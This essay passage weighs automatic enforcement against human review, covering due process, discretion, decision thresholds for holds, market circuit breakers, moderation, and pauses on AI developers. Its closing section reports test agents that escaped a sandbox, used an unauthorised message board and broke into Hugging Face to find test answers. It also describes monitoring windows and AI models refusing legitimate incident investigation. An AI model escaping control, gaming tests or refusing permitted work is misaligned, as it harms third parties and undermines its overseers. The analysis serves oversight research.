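Whether the appeals were worth hearing then depends on which mistake is worse. Huq points out that a benefit given to the wrong applicant may be one that a needier person doesn't get, so wrongly granting a home may not be the lesser mistake. The count also leaves out what the agency could learn if the 24 wrongful refusals had a common cause. Huq suspects that an institutional check such as regular audits would be steadier than relying on whoever happens to complain. That may be true if the auditors look for false positives as hard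 as for false negatives.

Most of the due process argument would not apply to a monitor that never erred, because a hearing on the facts could only confirm the finding or introduce a mistake. People would still need notice and reasons so that they could plan around the loss, but a machine can send those. Even with fallible systems, the argument requires a hearing in time for anyone who objects, not an official's review of every case. The delay that Coglianese and Lehr propose could allow for such a hearing.

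### Excusing people whom the rule fits badly

The Dutch owner whose moped lay in pieces in a shed had broken the insurance rule, so even a flawless monitoring system would have issued the fine. The owner needed a person who could decide that the fine made no sense.

In *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement* (2008), the law professor Jonathan Zittrain writes that law has had "flexible borders", partly because police and prosecutors choose when to enforce it. Legislators can therefore set a speed limit without listing every emergency. *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (Rich, 2013) gives the examples of a driver rushing an injured person to hospital and a captain who enters an embargoed port in a storm. Normally a prosecutor drops such a case or a court accepts that the breach was necessary. A machine that applies the same text without police, prosecutors or courts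 enforces a stricter law than the legislature had reason to expect.

Citron prefers automation where consistency matters more than discretion. She would keep human decisions where the law says an official "may" act, or where people can plead circumstances that software can't anticipate. By that test, software could decide whether a car was speeding, but a person would have to decide whether the driver had a good reason.

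One objection to leaving decisions to people is that discretion lets in prejudice. Regulation by architecture treats everyone the same way, as when a speed bump jolts every car regardless of who is driving. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS, 2010) names several legal scholars who favour more of this kind of regulation because it is less discriminatory or more effective.

Huq's evidence comes from American criminal sentencing. Federal judges had to follow sentencing guidelines, which he describes as a very elementary algorithm, until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. Differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply and in some jurisdictions almost doubled. One study found that being assigned to a harsh judge could add six months to a defendant's sentence, and some studies found that racial disparities also grew. Huq also cites research in which probation officers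 overrode a risk-assessment tool and made its predictions less accurate.

The sentencing figures are good evidence of inconsistency, but they can't show which sentences were right, and Huq accepts that a disparity doesn't prove a fault by itself. The figures also concern judges who could raise a sentence as well as lower it, whereas an official who can only excuse people can't leave anyone worse off than the rule would. That power can still be unfair if, for example, officers excuse drivers who remind them of themselves while everyone else pays the full fine. Citron suggests software that makes officials enter their reasons and the weight they gave to each factor, which would at least let an auditor see the pattern.

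Another answer is to write better rules. The Dutch vehicle authority eventually did, though too late for the people already in debt. Legislators can also put exceptions into the code, as AgenticRei does with its dispensations, but Rich warns that any exception invites abuse. For example, if a car that couldn't speed had an override button for medical emergencies, drivers would soon use it when they were late for work.

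Whether someone must consider an excuse before enforcement depends on whether a mistake can be corrected afterward. An official can cancel a fine a month later, but no later decision helps a driver whose speed limiter kept them from getting to the hospital faster.

It is also less clear now that only a person can excuse a violation. Citron wrote in 2008 that agencies can't automate policies that require discretion. In 2020, Huq saw no reason to think that machines could make decisions with a moral element in the foreseeable future. Language models have weakened both claims, since a model can read a driver's account of a trip to the hospital and assess it as an excuse. The law professor Noam Kolt, in *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), thinks AI agents may eventually decide for themselves which laws to enforce, how, and against whom.

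The argument from discretion therefore still applies to a monitor that enforces the written rule perfectly, but it would not apply to one that also excused people as wisely as a good official does. An objection to that second monitor would need a different reason.

### Judgement from someone who can answer for it

In *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* (2019), law professor Frank Pasquale imagines a red-light camera that takes fines straight from drivers' bank accounts, with no appeal. No official's bias could affect such a fine, which appeals to some admirers of automated law. Pasquale objects that the system only moves responsibility from officials and judges to the people who wrote the code. He thinks a legitimate legal decision needs reasons that a responsible person has put into words. In a shorter statement of the argument, he adds that managers and bureaucrats should not be able to "hide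 behind" algorithms.

He doesn't want an accountable human to make every decision. He thinks it makes sense for a chatbot to issue fishing licences. The hard cases lie between that and robot judges handing down prison sentences, which even the keenest supporters of legal automation don't want.

Pasquale's argument combines two separate ideas, understanding and answerability. The first is that whoever takes away someone's home should know what losing a home is like. The second is that someone should have to defend the decision to the person it harms, and face consequences if they can't. A language model can now write a clear and courteous explanation, which weakens his claim that software can't supply the kind of reasons that due process needs, but nobody can sack the model or take it to court.

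Huq mostly objects to the idea that people show more understanding than machines. A defendant with no legal training may find a criminal court as baffling as an algorithm. Being judged in a few minutes by an official who is a stranger can be humiliating, and the official may dislike the person. Huq mentions Woebot, a therapy chatbot that people find easier to talk to because they don't feel judged, and suggests that welfare claimants, who often face stigma, might also prefer a machine. He suspects that our children will find machine decisions ordinary.

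Insisting on human judgement can also lead to worse results. Huq reports that in 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to relying on human choices and found far fewer.

Woebot is weak evidence for Huq's view, because its users chose to talk to it and it had no power over them. People may feel differently about a machine that can stop their income. The psychologist Tom Tyler and others have found that people are more willing to obey the law after an official has given them a hearing, although later researchers have challenged that evidence. Huq also admits that he may have no complete answer to someone who believes that a state's moral authority depends on involving people personally in its decisions. He doesn't find that idea compelling, and more data is unlikely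 to settle the disagreement.

Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the system should meet industry standards and not rely on flawed training data. He limits the right to decisions that agencies make in large numbers and have enough past data to predict, which excludes much of what courts do in trials.

Even if the monitor never makes a mistake, respect for the people it affects is still a reason to involve a human. A correct finding can ruin someone's life, and that person may reasonably want somebody to face them and defend it. But this doesn't always require a human to review each decision before it is enforced. A named official could answer for a whole system of parking fines and explain any particular fine on request. Prior review makes more sense for a prison sentence or the removal of a child, where an explanation afterwards is a poor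 substitute. The argument matters little when a monitor blocks an AI agent's command, unless a person behind the agent bears the loss.

### Room to break bad laws

In 2006 a federal court in Marshall, Texas, ordered the satellite television company EchoStar to disable the recording function in millions of boxes already in customers' homes. A jury had found that the boxes infringed a TiVo patent. EchoStar could switch the function off remotely because the boxes regularly contacted it for updates. The order was on hold during an appeal when Zittrain described it. He observes that nobody raids houses to take back fake Rolexes from buyers. Connected devices remove the need to enter homes, and Zittrain feared that regulators who had enforced rules leniently would stop doing so.

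He had in mind three ways of controlling people through their devices. A manufacturer can design a device so that it can't do a forbidden thing, change it remotely later, or use it to watch its owner. The first two can make a breach impossible, while the third makes a breach easier to detect.

Rich focuses on making breaches impossible. He uses the term "impossibility structures" for government mandates that aim to make a whole class of crime impossible.

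Measures that make a crime impossible could stop protests that depend on breaking the law, such as the sit-ins of the civil rights movement or the burning of draft cards during the Vietnam War. They could also prevent test cases, because nobody can challenge a conviction under a law that nobody can break. The Supreme Court struck down Virginia's ban on interracial marriage after Mildred and Richard Loving had been convicted under it. Gregory Lee Johnson's conviction led to the end of Texas's ban on flag burning, and the convictions of John Geddes Lawrence and Tyrone Garner led to the end of the state's ban on private gay sex. Rich adds that trials are public, whereas people may not notice that an option has gone, or may not know that the government removed it.

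Kolt extends the worry from blocking to punishment. Governments have never had enough staff to detect every offence, but AI agents working at superhuman speed and scale could detect and penalise even the most minor ones. They could police online conversation, for example. Kolt fears this would crush civil disobedience, and that people who wanted to challenge a law might face a penalty before they could make their case in court.

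Automatic punishment poses different risks from automatic blocking. If software fined everyone who broke a rule, any of them could still bring a test case, provided a court would hear it. The threat to protest is greater, because if software froze people's bank accounts within a minute of their joining a sit-in, the protest might end before a reporter arrived.

One reply is that people put up with bad laws because the police rarely enforce them, so perfect enforcement would get those laws repealed. Rich gives a supporting example. In the 1970s, American regulators briefly required new cars to have a device that made it impossible to drive without a seat belt. After a public outcry, Congress took away the regulators' power to require it. But the device annoyed nearly every driver. Virginia's marriage ban affected few couples, so enforcing it perfectly would not have troubled most voters.

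The argument from civil disobedience is also weak where hardly anyone thinks the law is unjust. Rich developed his analysis to assess a sensor that would stop a car from starting if its driver was over the alcohol limit. There may be other objections to that sensor, but drunk drivers don't need room for civil disobedience. However, legislators rarely think their own laws are unjust, so they are badly placed to decide which ones people should still be able to break.

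This is the one argument of the four that gets stronger as monitors improve. Human review alone doesn't answer it, because an official who confirmed every correct finding would enforce the law as completely as the machine, only more slowly. Enforcement would be less complete only if officials were allowed to let real breaches go, or if review cost too much for the state to pursue every case. Huq considers the second possibility. Machine decisions make it cheaper for a state to use its powers, so requiring a person should make it use them less, and the slowness of human review is then partly a benefit. He sees the appeal of this for lethal drones, but thinks its value depends on the power in question and doubts that an individual right to a human decision is the best way to achieve it.

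### Who asks for prior review now

Few of these writers want a person to approve every intervention. Calo and Citron, in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021), argue that agencies should adopt new tools only when doing so strengthens the basis of their legitimacy. This condition applies to whole systems, and a system could meet it without prior review of each case. Kolt, who doesn't ask for prior review either, wants developers to design AI agents that comply with the law, and researchers to work out how people can keep their agency in a legal system that AI is changing.

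In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a computer-generated risk score can't be the deciding factor in whether an offender can be safely supervised in the community, so a judge has to decide. European data protection law gives people a broader right against fully automated decisions, with exceptions.

Pope Leo XIV told a group of AI scientists on October 30, 2026, that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight (Catholic World News, 2026, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*). That list would not include a parking fine. He also warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, a concern close to Pasquale's. "Oversight" might mean that a person approves each decision, or only that a person supervises and can step in. The difference matters a great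 deal for lethal force, because a supervisor who notices a mistake a second late can't undo it.

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models (*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, THE Journal, 2026). The draft ranks human control above a model's capability, its autonomy and finishing the task. It requires models to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. In October Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task (*Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, The Next Web, 2026).

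Neither the draft's shutdown rule nor Nadella's proposal requires a person to approve a model's actions beforehand or a monitor's decision to block them. A company could follow both and still let software halt its AI agents automatically, as long as the agents complied and a person could also halt them.

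## The case for automatic holds and human final decisions

Under the compromise position, a machine may impose a hold as soon as it finds a breach, but only a person may make the loss final. If a bank's software detects signs that a thief is emptying an account, it can freeze the transfers at once, and an employee later decides whether to release the money. Baseball's challenge system reverses this order. An umpire calls the pitch, and a machine makes the final decision if a player objects.

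A hold is useful because it makes the case less urgent. The thief can't take any more money, so the employee has time to phone the customer and look at the records. Without a hold, every minute the employee spends thinking may cost the customer money. The remaining question is how likely fraud must be before the system imposes a hold.

### When to act first

Let p be the chance that the machine's finding is right, H the harm that a real breach would do while the case awaits human review, and C the harm that a wrongful hold does until someone lifts it.

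Waiting does harm only if the finding is right, so its expected cost is p × H. Acting first does harm only if the finding is wrong, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C. Acting first is therefore better when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

Adding p × C to both sides and dividing by C + H gives

p > C / (C + H)

Suppose a thief would do 100 units of harm before an employee could look at the case. If a wrongful freeze does 20 units of harm to an honest customer, the bank should freeze the account when the chance of theft is above 20 / 120, or about 17%. This means freezing some accounts even when the alarm is probably false. If a wrongful freeze does 80 units of harm, the threshold rises to 80 / 180, or about 44%.

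Those two costs could describe the same freeze with different review times. If an honest customer loses 20 for each day without the account, C is 20 when employees review the case within a day and 80 when they take four. H stays at 100 because the thief needs only minutes. A finding with a 30% chance of being right would therefore justify a freeze if review takes one day, but not if it takes four. A company that cuts its review staff should require a higher probability before its software freezes an account, though a company trying to save money will probably be tempted to accept a lower one.

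By the same rule, the software shouldn't impose the final sanction. Once the hold is in place, waiting for a person to review the case does little further harm, so H falls towards zero and the threshold rises towards 100%. Even when the software's confidence is 99%, there is almost no benefit in confiscating the money before that review.

Combining automatic holds with human final decisions answers the argument that people are too slow, provided the hold stops the harm. It doesn't answer the argument that there are too many cases, because someone still has to review every account the software freezes. It also won't satisfy people who want machines to decide because human decisions are inconsistent.

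### What the rule leaves out

The rule needs a real probability, and many monitors don't provide one. Nobody has calibrated the scores from Kaptein and colleagues' policy engine, for example, so comparing a score of 0.3 with a threshold of 17% would be meaningless. A monitor's precision is a better guide, but it is an average, so a fraud monitor with 60% precision overall may be right far less often about customers who have just moved abroad.

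The rule also ignores who bears each harm. If a bank has to refund stolen money, it bears H, while the honest customer bears most of C. If the customer loses 80 and the bank counts only a quarter of that, it will use a threshold of 17% when it should use 44%. Even a bank that counted the whole loss would still have to decide whether $100 matters more to a customer who can't buy food than to its shareholders.

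The case for automatic holds also assumes that someone eventually lifts the wrongful ones. Suppose a wrongful hold does 20 units of harm if a person reviews it promptly but 400 if nobody ever does, and a quarter of wrongful holds never get a review. The average harm is 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 400, or 115, which puts the threshold for a hold at about 53%. A hold can therefore be unjustifiable if the appeals process misses some cases, even if most people get their accounts back quickly.

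Someone who thinks people have a right to a hearing before any serious loss won't accept this arithmetic. For them, no benefit to the bank justifies taking away an innocent customer's money without asking, even for a week.

### Stock-market circuit breakers

American stock exchanges have used automatic holds since the late 1980s, after the crash of October 1987. Their market-wide circuit breakers stop trading in all shares when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls far enough below the previous day's close:

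- A fall of 7% stops trading for 15 minutes.
- A fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes.
- A fall of 20% stops it for the rest of the day.

The two shorter halts apply only before 3:25 p.m., since the market closes at four.

When the 15 minutes are over, the exchange that lists each share reopens trading in it with an auction, which matches the waiting buy and sell orders at a single price. Exchange staff supervise the auction, but they don't have to decide first that the fall was justified. A circuit breaker is therefore a hold that expires automatically, without the human decision that the compromise calls for.

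The circuit breaker can do without one because it doesn't accuse anybody, since a 7% fall breaks no rule. The closest thing to p is the chance that the fall comes from panic or faulty software rather than a real drop in what the companies are worth. The circuit breaker doesn't estimate that chance. It gives traders 15 minutes to find out, and a delay that short does most investors little harm.

In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, the 7% trigger stopped trading on four days. Trading stopped within about five minutes of the opening on the 9th, 12th and 16th, and in the early afternoon on the 18th. The index never reached the 13% trigger. It closed down 7.6%, 9.5%, 12.0% and 5.2% on the four days, so on the first three it ended lower than when trading had stopped.

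That doesn't show the halts failed, because they were meant to give people time to think, and the news really was bad. In 2021, a working group of exchanges and other industry firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. But the exchanges were judging their own system, and nobody can know how those four days would have gone without it.

A halt can also cause some of the selling it is meant to interrupt. When the index is down 6%, an investor who had planned to sell gradually over the afternoon may sell everything at once, before a halt makes selling impossible. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which a circuit breaker makes prices more volatile and more likely to reach the trigger.

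A magnet effect may have occurred in China in January 2016. A new circuit breaker stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Both halts took effect on the first day of use. Three days later, prices fell 5% soon after the opening, and when trading resumed, the fall reached 7% within a few minutes. The authorities suspended the system that night. The gap of only two percentage points gave investors an obvious reason to sell before the second halt, but Chinese shares were already falling for other reasons, so the episode doesn't prove a magnet effect.

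The decision rule leaves this out because it treats H as fixed. A thief who knows that a bank freezes an account after three suspicious transfers will make the first two as large as possible. The bank can keep its trigger secret, but then honest customers can't learn how to avoid setting it off.

### EFF's conditions for automated moderation

Online platforms came close to this compromise early in the pandemic, when they had fewer human moderators and relied more on software. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, set out its conditions for automated moderation in the title of York and McSherry (2020), *Automated Moderation Must be Temporary, Transparent and Easily Appealable*.

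Some platforms had already limited what their software could do alone. EFF reported that Twitter would issue only temporary suspensions, and that YouTube would issue a strike, a formal mark against a user, only when it had "high confidence" that a video broke its rules. Software could still remove a post by mistake, but several companies said that automatic removals wouldn't count against a user's record, according to the Dangerous Speech Project.

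EFF, however, used "temporary" to mean that the whole arrangement should end. It wanted platforms to promise publicly to restore and expand human review as soon as the crisis was over, because emergency measures often outlast the emergency. Six years later, York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, concluded that this had happened and that automated moderation was now permanent. Even if each hold lasts only a few days, the scheme that produces the holds evidently needs an end date too.

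In its July 2026 recommendations, EFF accepts that automation will stay. It recommends that software help human moderators, for instance by flagging posts and prioritizing urgent ones, while people interpret context and handle sensitive cases. Companies should disclose when and how they use automation and audit it regularly for bias, especially in languages with little training data. Users should be able to appeal and explain the context, and human moderators should decide those appeals promptly. EFF also asks lawmakers not to require automated moderation, even indirectly, as a law would if it fined platforms for leaving an illegal post up for more than a few minutes.

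For sensitive cases, this is stricter than the compromise, because a person would be involved from the start. But EFF also endorses the Santa Clara Principles, a set of content moderation standards that allow companies to use automated processes to remove posts or suspend accounts, but only with "sufficiently high confidence" in the quality and accuracy of those processes.

The Principles don't specify how high is sufficient, and the decision rule suggests that no single figure would do. EFF cites leaked documents from Meta, Facebook's owner, showing that algorithms meant to detect terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language content 77% of the time. If that means 77% of the deletions were mistakes, the precision was 23%. With H at 100, this would be high enough to justify hiding a post briefly if a wrongful hold did harm of 20, but far too low to justify removing it if a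 wrongful removal did harm of 80.

Some posts lose most of their value within hours. If a platform removes an announcement of a protest that night, restoring it the next day is useless. Other posts can matter for years as potential evidence of serious crimes, and EFF quotes a 2020 warning from Human Rights Watch that nobody can know how much of this evidence is disappearing through removals. A platform could reduce that loss by hiding a suspicious video from the public while keeping a copy, which would make the removal a hold that can be reversed.

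### When a hold does lasting harm

The main objection to the compromise is that a hold can do lasting damage before anyone reviews it. A customer can lose their flat because their bank account was frozen, and a suspended online account could put a shopkeeper out of business even if the platform never turned the suspension into a ban.

The decision rule often supports this objection. Suppose software suspects that a claimant isn't entitled to a benefit of $1,000 a month, and a review takes a month. If the software is right, waiting for the review costs the agency $1,000. If it is wrong, stopping the payment leads to missed rent and sometimes eviction, at an average cost of, say, $5,000. The threshold is $5,000 / $6,000, or 83%. If the agency could later recover half of any money it had wrongly paid, H would fall to $500 and the threshold would rise to 91%. Unless its software is very accurate,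 the agency should keep paying while it checks. Citron recommends something similar for different reasons.

Supporters of holds can reply that good design would limit the damage. The simplest safeguard is a time limit, such as requiring a person to review every hold within 48 hours. This keeps C low if the agency obeys the limit. But an overworked agency can miss a deadline as easily as it can neglect an appeal, and the delay harms the claimant.

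Automatic expiry gives the deadline some force, because a hold ends if nobody has confirmed it in time, and the agency bears the consequences of its own backlog. The software must not be able to renew the hold by itself, or it could extend the hold indefinitely without review. The drawback is that when reviewers are busy, holds on people who did break the rules also expire. Fraudsters could even set off thousands of false alarms so that the holds on their own accounts expired before anyone reviewed them.

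Compensation addresses who bears the harm. A bank that has to pay customers for wrongful freezes will count all of C when it sets its threshold. Payment should be automatic, since many people won't know they can claim. But the money can still come too late to help. A bank that owes compensation each time it lifts a freeze also has a reason not to lift it, so someone outside the bank would need to hear disputed cases.

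Designers can also limit what a hold covers. A bank might stop one suspicious transfer while leaving the customer able to pay rent and buy food. Where possible, this seems better than the other safeguards because it reduces the harm even if the reviewer is late and compensation is never paid.

### Stopping an AI developer

Lawmakers face a similar choice with AI developers. They can bar a company from using a new model for a fixed time, or they can let the company use it until someone proves that it is dangerous. Neither option requires a machine to make the finding, but the question is still who should bear the burden of waiting.

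Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejected a general pause in AI development but proposed legislation to slow it down. One proposal would limit recursive self-improvement, in which companies use AI models to build better ones. Lifland (2026) quotes the details in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. A company that had developed a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

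This hold resembles a circuit breaker. Nobody has to accuse the company of anything or show that its model is dangerous, and the hold ends automatically unless the agency extends it. It also covers only one use of the model.

Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very uncertain forecasts. Lifland supports the wait but wants it to be longer.

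Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for its own models as an experiment. Lifland estimates that keeping to it throughout would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Häggström imagines six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off, for which the 14-day waits would total only 84 days.

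Lifland's estimate for the longer wait also generously assumes that the wait would apply to every small improvement in a model. A law that applied only to "significantly greater" capabilities would give companies a reason to advance in steps too small to trigger it, much as investors adjust their trading when a market halt is near.

A bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress took nearly the opposite approach to dangerous models. Politico published the confidential draft on October 16, 2026, about six weeks before Amodei's essay. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would let the Commerce Department block a model only by petitioning a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend one. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death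 or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators who had examined the model. The court would also have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

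In the decision rule's terms, the court would have to weigh C (the cost of a wrongful block) but not H (the damage a dangerous model would do while the case was pending), although the damage thresholds ensure that H is large. Suppose H is $10 billion and C is $500 million. Blocking then has the lower expected cost if the chance that the model is dangerous is 5% or higher. At a 30% chance, the expected cost of waiting is $3 billion and the expected cost of blocking is $350 million. Yet if a court read "foreseeable and imminent" to mean that the damage was more likely than not, it would refuse to block the model at that 30% chance.

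*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defends the court's role. Cimino wants courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace or chemical hazards, but argues that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse. The decision rule doesn't provide that protection, because it depends on an honest estimate of p, and an official who wanted to punish a company could exaggerate the danger. Cimino also accepts that the standard of proof can't be so high that nobody uses the power.

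Mowshowitz also takes the risk of abuse seriously, but he thinks the government must be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone. He points out that the workplace safety law already lets officials get a court order to stop an imminent danger without first notifying the employer. He adds that the government has already acted first in blocking Anthropic's Fable 5, but did so in an improvised way that damaged relations with allies. He would prefer a formal procedure that a company could quickly challenge in court.

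In his essay, Amodei moved partway towards the critics' position. He wants the government to have the power to block a model's release, as well as its training or use inside the company, if the risk to the public is unacceptable. Officials would have to follow a well-defined administrative process. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also argues that federal law should mainly set a minimum and let states go further in most areas. The leaked draft, by contrast, would have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, though Anthropic promised to revise the draft's wording on state law.

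A law could let the Commerce Department block a model immediately, with the block lapsing after two weeks unless a court extended it. American courts already issue temporary restraining orders on similar terms. In an emergency, a federal judge can grant one without hearing the other side, but it normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it.

The difficulty is deciding what should happen if the court misses its deadline. For a benefit claimant, the hold should lapse, because another month's payment costs the agency little. If a model might help someone release a bioweapon, letting it back into use before the court rules could be far worse than a few more days' delay. But if the block stayed in place until the court ruled, the department could keep a company's model off the market for months on a weak case, which is the kind of abuse Cimino wants to prevent.

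## Whether human review is too slow

The case for letting the machine act first and the case for automatic holds both rest on the assumption that people often decide too late. Human review is too slow if the time from detection to irreversible harm is shorter than the time a person needs to decide. This depends on what the system protects, and a company or agency can measure it.

Human review is too slow if the reviewer can't decide before the agent does something irreversible. If a monitor flags an agent that has just renamed 1,000 files, an engineer can take all afternoon to review it, because someone can change the names back. If the agent is about to e-mail the files to strangers, the engineer has to decide before the first e-mail is sent. Much of what people call slow human review is time when nobody is reviewing anything, rather than time spent deciding.

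### The parts of a delay

A response to a breach has four parts:

- Detection runs from the start of the breach to the monitor's finding.
- Notice runs from the finding to the moment when someone with the authority to act looks at it.
- Decision is the time that person spends understanding the case and choosing what to do.
- Action runs from that choice to the moment the intervention takes effect.

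The response comes in time if

detection + notice + decision + action < time from the start of the breach to irreversible harm

Suppose an intruder needs 60 minutes to find and copy a company's customer records. The monitor takes 20 minutes to spot the intruder, and the alert sits in an inbox for 25 minutes. An engineer spends 10 minutes deciding to disconnect the computer and another 15 finding someone who can do it. By then 70 minutes have passed, and the intruder finished copying the records 10 minutes earlier.

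The company could fix this and still leave the decision to the engineer. A better monitor might cut detection to five minutes, a pager might cut the time to notify the engineer to two, and a button that disconnects the computer might make acting on the decision almost instant. The whole response would then take 17 minutes, which still includes 10 minutes for the engineer to think.

If the intruder needed only 12 minutes, these improvements wouldn't be enough. The engineer would have seven minutes after detection but needs 10 to decide. Human decision is too slow only in a case like this. The company would have to let the software impose a hold or help the engineer decide faster, perhaps with a tool that gathers the evidence.

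Automatic enforcement can also be too slow, because it can't start until the monitor detects a problem. If an intruder needs 12 minutes and the monitor takes 15 to detect the intrusion, the records are gone before either a person or a machine can respond.

### Where the attack speeds come from

Two figures often support the claim that people are too slow. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi use one of them, 27 seconds, in their argument for AGIL. They also cite the other, 22 seconds for a "handoff".

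The 27-second figure comes from the security company CrowdStrike (2026) and describes the fastest case it observed in 2025. The average was 29 minutes, about 64 times as long. Both figures measure what CrowdStrike calls breakout time, the time between when a criminal gets into a network and when they move to another system in it.

Someone who is paged immediately and can disconnect a computer with one command has a fair chance of stopping an intruder who takes 29 minutes to reach a second computer, but someone who checks alerts every hour doesn't. Because 29 minutes is an average, a team that always took 25 minutes might still be too slow for a large share of intruders. A response after breakout can still be useful, since an intruder who has just reached a second computer may not have stolen or damaged anything yet.

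The 22-second figure describes the typical case only among attacks in which criminals who specialise in breaking into networks pass their access to another group, which might install ransomware. According to *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google Cloud's security firm Mandiant, the median time between the break-in and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, partly because the group that breaks in increasingly installs the other group's software as it does so. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that this division of labour appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations.

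The figure is still a good reason to look at minor alerts sooner. Mandiant warns that they can very quickly become major compromises, so an alert that a company used to leave until the morning may now need attention within minutes. A pager can notify someone that quickly.

Mandiant also found that intruders in 2025 went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 in the previous period, largely because of long-running espionage and North Koreans working undercover as IT staff. In those cases detection takes far longer than any decision, and neither an automatic response nor a human one can start until the intruder is detected.

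In a better example of a deadline too short for people, a coding agent wiped a startup's production database and its backups in nine seconds, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia launches safety platform to stop AI agents going rogue* (2026). No engineer could have read an alert and stopped the agent in that time, although a rule that made it ask first would have given an engineer time to decide.

### The Hugging Face incident

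In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. Agents running on those models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that accompanied it date most of the events. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) summarizes the victim's own chronology. Together they give this sequence:

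- **Late May:** A team inside OpenAI sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **June 27:** A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to the test, and the on-call staff advise that the test doesn't need to stop.
- **July 5:** After an outage, another alert leads responders to take the affected internal service offline the same day. Testing resumes on July 7.
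- **July 9:** The agents take the first of about 17,600 actions that Hugging Face later reconstructs.
- **July 11:** The agents reach Hugging Face's production systems. It is a Saturday.
- **July 13:** Hugging Face's security team cuts off network access, and the attack ends.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it, without knowing who.
- **July 19:** An alert about activity on OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation, and OpenAI begins stopping the tests.
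- **July 20:** OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face. It tells the public the next day.

After the June 27 alert, OpenAI's staff had two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face's production systems. They reviewed the alert in time to act, but decided that the test could continue. If software had paused the test automatically, the same people would presumably have restarted it.

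After the July 5 alert, responders shut the service down within a day, but testing was running again two days later. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the response didn't yet know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. An automatic shutdown would have saved a few hours, but it would not have helped them understand either of these things.

At Hugging Face, much of the delay seems to have come before anyone noticed the attack. noze reports that several security tools produced alerts during the attack, but these didn't get a high enough priority, so nobody saw its full extent while it was under way. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says AI-assisted detection eventually flagged the intrusion. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages a person within minutes on any day of the week.

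Hugging Face also used language models to go through the attack logs in hours instead of the usual days. But automatic enforcement delayed the urgent investigation with false positives. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that Anthropic's Opus and Fable models refused much of the work because of their safety guardrails. Hugging Face says that such guardrails can't distinguish someone investigating an attack from an attacker. The team switched to a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that it could run on its own computers.

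People may not always have days to respond, as they did in this incident. Forlini quotes a Hugging Face employee who noticed that the agent had only simulated every destructive cloud command it issued. An agent that actually ran those commands might have destroyed systems over the weekend, before anyone cut it off. Even in this incident, some harm was irreversible before anyone intervened, because the agents had copied private code and nobody can reliably take back a copy.

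### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires software to monitor the written reasoning of its most capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

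If staff used both limits in full, the agents would have an hour to act. On the busiest day of the attack they took 7,677 actions, an average of about 320 an hour, though most of their actions over the whole attack failed. An hour's delay would probably have been acceptable in an intrusion that lasted days, but it would be too late to stop a nine-second deletion.

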